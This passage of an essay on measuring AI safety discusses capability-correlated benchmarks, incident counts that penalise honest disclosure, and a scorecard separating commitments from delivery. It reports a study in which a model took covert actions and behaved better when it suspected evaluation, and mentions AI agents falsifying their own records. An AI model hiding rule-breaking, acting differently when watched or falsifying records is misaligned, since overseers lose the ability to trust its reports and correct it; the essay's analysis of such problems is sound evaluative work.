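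Other benchmarks did better, and small design choices mattered. The Brier score tests whether a model's confidence is warranted by averaging the squared gap between its stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It closely followed capability, because getting more answers right also improves the score. A measure that compares only average confidence with average accuracy did not follow capability closely. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

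A scorer can correct a safety score for capability. Suppose that, across many models, the safety score rises by 0.8 points for every point of capability. If a company's new model gains 15 points in capability and 14 in safety, capability alone predicts 12 of the safety points, which leaves two for anything else the company did.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. If a stronger model really misleads people less often, its users benefit whatever the cause. The benchmark is misleading only if readers take it as a measure of the company's effort or expect the improvement to extend to dangers that grow with capability.

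The 2024 correlations come from models that are now several generations old, and correcting for capability has since become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Errors in measuring capability carry over into the estimate of what remains after subtracting it.

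Another problem is that newer models may recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it. Cotra makes the same complaint about companies' alignment benchmarks in general, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the benchmark.

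Unpublished tests run by outsiders reduce the risk that a developer trains on the questions. They are less effective when a model can detect a test and behave differently, so scorers should also look for evidence from ordinary use.

### Why incident counts punish honest reporters

An incident count is a product of four things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × true incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

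The number of serious incidents that occur indicates how safe a company's AI systems are, but the number reported also depends on how many the company detects and discloses. Suppose two companies each run a million AI agents. The first has 20 serious incidents, detects 90% of them and discloses all of those, so it reports 18. The second has 60, detects 40% and discloses a quarter of those, so it reports six. If a score deducted points for each reported incident, the second company would lose fewer points despite having three times as many incidents.

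An outside reviewer could correct for this by searching a random sample of each company's records for incidents and checking what share of them the company had already disclosed. That share should be about 90% at the first company and about 10% at the second. Dividing the reported totals by those shares gives the true numbers, 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 6 / 0.1 = 60. The estimate will still be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, and AI agents sometimes falsify their own records, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

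Without such a sample, a scorer can give credit for a working reporting channel and prompt disclosure but leave the incident count out of the score. American aviation similarly limits the penalty for reporting. Since 1976 NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, has collected pilots' reports of unsafe events, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A scorer could still deduct points for an incident that a company knew about but someone else revealed.

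### A score that keeps promises and delivery apart

A workable score would report commitments and delivery separately, without averaging them into a single number. Readers could then see which governments and companies had delivered less than they promised and which had delivered more.

A new promise would earn provisional credit for a fixed time. For companies, six months would be a reasonable limit, because that is when Wang and colleagues want a progress report. Governments might get two or three years, because they have to pass budgets and hire people. After that, the promise would keep credit only in proportion to the share delivered, as in the multiplication rule described earlier. A slow but serious government would have time to act, while one that never acted would eventually lose its credit.

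Each delivery indicator would have one of four results. "Delivered" means the scorer has evidence of the work. "Absent" means the scorer checked a source that would have recorded the work and did not find it, as when an official list of authorities has no entry for a country. "Unknown" means no such source was available. "Not applicable" covers cases such as a company that builds no image models and so has nothing to label. Unknown results would widen the published range of a score instead of counting as zero or being left out of the average.

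Every result would also carry the date of its evidence and the name of the observer. Evidence about a company might expire after a year, or sooner if the company replaced its framework or released a much more capable model. Evidence about a national agency could last longer. Four promises from this history would look like this in December 2026:

| Promise | Result | Observer | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
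| Rwanda: a Responsible AI Office (April 2023) | Absent; a new agency may take over some of its work | Outside researchers and the press | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for superalignment (July 2023) | Unknown; press reports indicate that the team did not get it | Journalists citing unnamed insiders | May 2024, expired |
| Anthropic: embedded outside evaluators (September 2026) | Delivered in part, with major redactions | METR, chosen by the company | November 2026 |
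| Anthropic: a six-week training delay to improve security and alignment (November 2026) | Provisional; results due after January | The company itself | November 2026 |

This format is harder than a ranking for newspapers to report and for ministers to turn into a goal. Using it would weaken the reputational pressure that makes some governments and companies act, although it would also remove some of the reward for writing documents. Publishers who want to keep a headline ranking could rank organisations on delivery alone and print their commitments alongside.

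### What it would cost poorer countries and smaller firms

Producing proof is expensive. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or more than half a year of one person's work, not counting the time of Anthropic's own staff. A large developer can absorb that easily, but it would be a serious burden for a company with 20 employees. Similarly, a government ministry with a dozen people working on AI may have to move one of them from carrying out inspections to documenting them.

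Delivery scores would also favour countries that already keep good public records. Poorer countries would get more "unknown" results even where officials were doing the work, and donors or investors might read "unknown" as "no". Index makers could pay local researchers to interview officials and visit offices, as the Global Index on Responsible AI partly does by employing experts in each country, but they would then probably have to cover fewer countries or publish less often.

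Some requirements should depend on the risk. A country with no frontier developer does not need a laboratory that can test frontier models, and small states could get credit for a share in a regional one. Counting a shared laboratory in full for every member would inflate scores again, so each country would have to show that its own officials had used it.

A scorer could require outside testing and audits only of companies whose models approach the frontier, and accept sampled records from the rest. Company size is a poor guide to which companies need the stricter checks. SB 53 requires a published framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company can still release a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying one that a larger company has published. A threshold based on capabilities would cover such a model, but someone would have to test the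 model to know whether it met the threshold.
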